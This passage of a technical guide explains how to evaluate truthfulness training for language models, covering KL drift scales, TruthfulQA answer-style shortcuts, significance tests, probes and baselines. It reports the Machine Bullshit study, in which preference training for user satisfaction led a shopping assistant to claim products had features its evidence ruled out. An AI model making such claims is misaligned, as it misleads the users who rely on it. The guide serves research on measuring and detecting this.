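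Next, the developer should test the student on the facts that the training taught, using new wording. If the student can't produce them, any gain elsewhere probably has another cause. The developer should take several samples per question as well as the most likely answer, because a model whose most likely answer is true can still repeat the myth in many of its samples. If another model supplied the target, the test should include questions that model gets wrong, to check whether the student inherited its errors.

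Testing the student on new questions from other sources shows whether it has learned more than the format of its training data. Li and colleagues applied the settings they had found on TruthfulQA to three other benchmarks. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (a set of Google searches), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. This is some evidence of transfer, but in all three tests the model chose between given answers. On the first two, it only had to rank the true answer above a false one written by GPT-4.

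If the model states its confidence, the developer should measure both calibration and ranking, on new questions as well as familiar ones.

Reverse KL and self-distillation can narrow the student's distribution, so the next thing to check is the variety of its answers. One way is to sample 16 answers to each question that has several right answers and count the distinct true ones. On questions the model gets wrong, the samples show whether it now repeats a single error.

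General ability should be tested too, because a model can score well on truthfulness after losing nearly all its other abilities. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) changed the weights of Llama-3-8B to make it prefer true answers. With their recommended edit, which changed relatively few components, the model scored 53.1% on TruthfulQA and averaged 62.7% on tests of mathematics, programming and common sense. When they spread the edit over all the components, the model scored 58.0% on TruthfulQA but 0% on each of the other three tests.

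The last test measures drift, which is the KL divergence between the trained model and the original on text unrelated to the training. It can reveal changes in areas the other tests don't cover.

### What a KL value means

A KL of 0.4 means little without something to compare it with. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) measures the KL between many pairs of models on the same 10,000 texts, averaging 972 bytes each. The values are in bits per byte of text, so models with different tokenizers can be compared.

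| Models compared | KL, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in pre-training | 0.01–0.05 |
| The same model trained from different random seeds | about 0.1 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Before and after 8-bit quantisation | 0.44 |
| Before and after 4-bit quantisation | 0.49 |
| Random pairs of the same type, such as two Llama-2 models | 0.95 |
| Random pairs across all types | 2.2 |

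Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. The last five values are medians, and the one for fine-tuning comes from 66 pairs of models. Truthfulness training that produces a drift of 0.40 has changed the model about as much as fine-tuning usually does. A drift of 0.95 would make the model as different from the original as another model of the same type.

Training code usually reports KL in nats per token, so a developer has to convert it to bits per byte before using this scale. At about four bytes per token, which is typical of English text, 0.40 bits per byte is 0.40 × 4 × 0.693, or about 1.1 nats per token. Li and colleagues report a KL of 0.40 per token for Inference-Time Intervention on LLaMA-7B. If they used natural logarithms, this is only about 0.14 bits per byte.

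The method of measurement matters too. Kishino and colleagues did not add up the divergence at each token. They took each text's log probability under both models and used half the variance of the difference:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_x\big[\log p_1(x)-\log p_2(x)\big]$$

At 0.40 bits per byte, the standard deviation of this difference is about 23 nats per text. The texts have an estimated entropy of 0.71 bits per byte, or about 480 nats per text, so the spread is around 5% of the total. Comparing 0.40 directly with 0.71 would make the change look much larger. The formula is accurate for models that are close together, and a spread of 23 nats may mean these models are too far apart. The scale is therefore most useful for comparing models measured in the same way.

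Low average drift on ordinary text also doesn't show that the model has kept its old facts, because the average can stay low even when a few facts change a lot. Raising the probability of a true answer from 0.001 to 0.9 gives a KL of 5.89 nats at that token. If such a token occurs once in a thousand, the average rises by only 0.006 nats per token, or 0.002 bits per byte.

The choice of text can also lower the measured KL. Li and colleagues' fine-tuned LLaMA had a KL of only 0.01, but they had alternated between TruthfulQA answers and Open Web Text during training, and then measured drift on Open Web Text. Kishino and colleagues used only texts from the Pile and did not examine how the scale changes with other kinds of text.

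### What TruthfulQA misses

Researchers often tune a method on some TruthfulQA questions and test it on the others. For their main results, Li and colleagues split the questions in half, found the truthful directions on one half and tested on the other, then swapped them. Sun and colleagues' TruthfulQA scores are all multiples of 1/409, which suggests they tested on half of the 817 questions. The two halves of such a split share no questions, but they have the same authors, topics and style of answer.

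That style gives away some of the answers. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. Someone who always picked the answer with the opening negation, and guessed when both or neither had one, would score

$$0.5+\tfrac12(0.25-0.06)=0.595$$

or about 60%, without reading a question. A loss that trains the student on half the benchmark could teach it this rule, and the rule would work on the other half.

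Picking the odd one out worked well on the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA because several false options were often paraphrases of each other. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy with the questions hidden.

Evans and colleagues argued that past results were probably valid, because nearly all models scored higher on the newer two-option version than on the version with the longer list. If the extra options had given away the answer, capable models should have done better with the list. However, a guess is right half the time with two options and only about a fifth of the time with five, so one would expect higher scores on the new version even if models had made some use of the paraphrases.

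The two-option version still has shortcuts. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, covering negation, hedging, length and word choice. It picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy without being given the questions. Negation mattered most. They note that "no" is often the right way to answer a question about a misconception, so the pattern isn't simply a mistake by the question writers.

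A language model can do even better from the answer options alone. Namjoo and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to choose this way, and it was right 83% of the time. But *BenchMarker* (2026) warns that such figures overstate the problem, because a model can often work out the question from the options. Someone who reads "the gum passes through you" and "the gum stays for seven years" can infer the question and answer it from real knowledge. The same audit searched for a sample of TruthfulQA questions and found 47% of them online, so they may also have been in models' pre-training data.

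A model's multiple-choice scores can improve without its free answers becoming more truthful, so a developer who cares about free answers has to test them. The half-trained gum model's MC2 improved, but it still answered with the myth. Fine-tuning LLaMA had the reverse effect, making its free answers true more often while its MC1 fell slightly.

Free-form answers need a judge to score them, and automatic judges make mistakes. *HalluLens* (2025), which presents a newer hallucination benchmark, notes that the GPT-3 judge from Lin and colleagues is deprecated. Later papers have to use other judges, so their scores are hard to compare with older ones.

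Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time on true and false answers alike. If the real share of true answers rises from 40% to 60%, the measured share rises only from 42% to 58%. Random errors like these make gains look smaller. Errors that depend on style are more dangerous, because they can make a gain appear where there is none. If training makes the model hedge more and the judge tends to accept hedged falsehoods, the score rises although the claims are no better. Li and colleagues checked for this by having people mark answers without knowing which model wrote them. The judge had slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness, but they saw no sign that it was biased towards either model.

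Adding another benchmark helps only if it doesn't share these flaws. Namjoo and colleagues also ran their classifier on 13 others. Its ranking score, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.715 on TruthfulQA. On HaluEval QA, a hallucination benchmark, it was 0.973, because the false answers averaged 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3. The later benchmark HaluBench takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA. On BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, the classifier scored only 0.525.

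Namjoo and colleagues also released a subset of 476 TruthfulQA pairs on which their classifier scores 0.528. A developer could use this subset together with free-form answers, the FactScore procedure for biographies and the MASK benchmark for honesty under pressure. Questions written after the training data was fixed would also be useful, since nobody could have tuned the method on them.

### How large a gain has to be

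A score on a limited number of questions is only an estimate. For accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. On the 817 TruthfulQA questions, with accuracy near 50%, this is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{817}}\approx0.01749$$

or about 1.7 percentage points. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error $\sqrt2$ times as large, about 2.5 points. A gain of 3 points is therefore only 1.2 standard errors. If training had no effect, a difference at least this large, in one direction or the other, would appear about 23% of the time. A 3-point gain is not evidence by itself. With half the questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points and the difference one of 3.5.

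A paired comparison is sharper. Both models answer the same questions, and many questions are easy for both or hard for both. These add noise to each score but none to the difference. Let $b$ be the number of questions that training fixed and $c$ the number it broke. The gain is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of

$$\frac1n\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

| Questions fixed | Questions broken | Gain | Standard error | Gain ÷ standard error |
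|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 20 | 3.1 points | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 170 | 145 | 3.1 points | 2.2 | 1.4 |

The gain is the same in both rows, but only the top row is good evidence that training helped. Readers can't tell these cases apart when a paper publishes only the two scores. The changed questions are also the best ones to check by hand, since someone can review 65 pairs of answers in an afternoon.

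For scores such as ECE, which don't have a simple formula for a confidence interval, a developer can use a paired bootstrap. This draws questions at random with replacement, keeps both models' answers to each question together, and recomputes the difference between the models' scores. After thousands of repeats, the middle 95% of the differences gives a 95% confidence interval.

Neither method accounts for the randomness of training, so the developer should repeat the run with several random seeds. Choosing a checkpoint by its test score also tends to overstate its accuracy. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 2.7 points above the true accuracy on average. Checkpoints from one run make many of the same errors, which reduces this bias, but choosing the checkpoint on a separate set of questions avoids it.

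### What the model says and what it represents

A model's answers can change without a change in what it represents as true. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with an AI shopping assistant. A user wanted a product with a certain feature, and the assistant had information about the cheapest option. That information confirmed the feature in a third of the scenarios, ruled it out in another third, and left it uncertain in the rest. The researchers compared Llama-3-8B before and after preference training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

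The table gives the share of the assistant's claims in per cent.

| Information given to the assistant | Before: "has it" | "Unknown" | "Lacks it" | After: "has it" | "Unknown" | "Lacks it" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5 | 8.8 | 3.7 | 97.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Not stated | 20.9 | 62.3 | 16.8 | 84.5 | 9.7 | 5.8 |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8 | 26.3 | 61.9 | 67.9 | 6.3 | 25.8 |

They summarised each half of the table with Cramér's V, which is 0 when claims are unrelated to the evidence and 1 when the evidence fully determines them. For a table with three rows and three columns it is

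$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{2n}}$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the counts are from those expected if claims and evidence were unrelated, and $n$ is the number of claims. V fell from 0.575 to 0.269, and the 95% confidence interval for the drop was 0.278 to 0.334.

Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model took to be true by asking about the feature in a multiple-choice format and recording the probability of the first token of its reply. Their Bullshit Index, which is 1 minus the absolute correlation between this probability and the explicit claim, rose by 0.285 after training. They conclude that the model had become more "uncommitted" to reporting the facts than confused about them.

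The estimate of the model's belief comes from its multiple-choice answers, which are also outputs. It can show that the model's multiple-choice and conversational answers differed, but not what the model represents internally. This matters for a distribution-matching loss because the loss acts directly on output probabilities and could change the multiple-choice answer as easily as the conversational one.

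A probe, which is a classifier trained on a model's internal activations, avoids this problem but has others. Li and colleagues' best probe on a single attention head distinguished true TruthfulQA answers from false ones with 83.3% accuracy. They split the answers at random, so paraphrases of one answer could appear in both the training and validation data. Some of the accuracy may also come from surface features such as negation. A better test would keep all the answers to a question in the same set and compare the probe with a classifier that uses only surface features.

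A developer can also ask questions that depend on the fact without repeating it. If a model has been trained to say that swallowed gum passes through you, the developer could ask whether gum that a child swallowed in March will show up in a stomach scan in December. If the model says yes, it has probably learned a sentence rather than the fact. If it says no, the correction has spread beyond the training question, but this doesn't prove that the model's internal representation changed.

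### Baselines

A simpler method might have produced the same gain over the untrained model from the same data. To tell whether the distribution-matching loss caused the gain, the developer needs three other results to compare with.

A prompt is one baseline for the new loss. In the LLaMA experiment, putting example answers in the prompt raised the combined truth and informativeness score to 49.5%, compared with 36.1% from fine-tuning. If a prompt does as well as the new loss, training with the loss has at most removed the need to include the prompt each time.

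Comparing a new loss with **plain fine-tuning on the same answers** shows whether the soft labels add anything to the data. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B on answers labelled as truthful. Training all the weights brought modest gains on TruthfulQA, usually with a noticeable loss of general ability. Training a rank-1 LoRA, the smallest kind, had little effect on truthfulness. A new loss should therefore beat plain fine-tuning at the same level of general ability, and not only on TruthfulQA.

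**Preference training.** DPO on pairs of true and false answers to the same questions is the fair comparison, since DPO can use the false answers too. General preference training for helpfulness is too weak a baseline. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained this way scored much lower on TruthfulQA than a model prompted with 50 examples, and the shopping experiment shows that training for user satisfaction can make false claims more common.

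All the baselines should have the same data as the new loss and a similar amount of tuning. If a developer tries twenty settings for the new loss and one for DPO, the comparison partly measures the extra tuning.

### Finding the cause of a bad result

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| More answers are true, but fewer are informative | The model abstains more | Count answers that are both true and informative |
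| MC2 rises, but free answers stay the same | The myth has lost probability but is still the most likely answer | Compare the probabilities of truth and myth at the token where they part |
| TruthfulQA improves, but questions from other sources don't | The model has learned the style of the benchmark's answers | Score it on the 476-pair subset, and again with the questions hidden |
| The model learns new facts but loses old ones | The new facts interfere with the old | Repeat the run without the new facts, then with a KL anchor |
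| KL to the teacher falls, but accuracy doesn't rise | The teacher is wrong, or continues the student's errors | Have the teacher answer alone, then from the student's unfinished answers |
| The model answers the trained question correctly but gets its consequences wrong | It has learned a sentence rather than a fact | Ask reworded questions and questions that depend on the fact |
| ECE improves, but ranking is near chance | The model states nearly the same confidence every time | Compare its Brier score with that of always stating its overall accuracy |
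| The model repeats one wrong answer in every sample | Training has narrowed its distribution | Repeat the run with forward KL and count distinct answers |
| TruthfulQA improves, but general ability collapses | The update is too strong or affects too much of the model | Reduce its strength and compare methods at equal general ability |
| The gain disappears with a new random seed | The gain was noise | Run several seeds and compare the models question by question |
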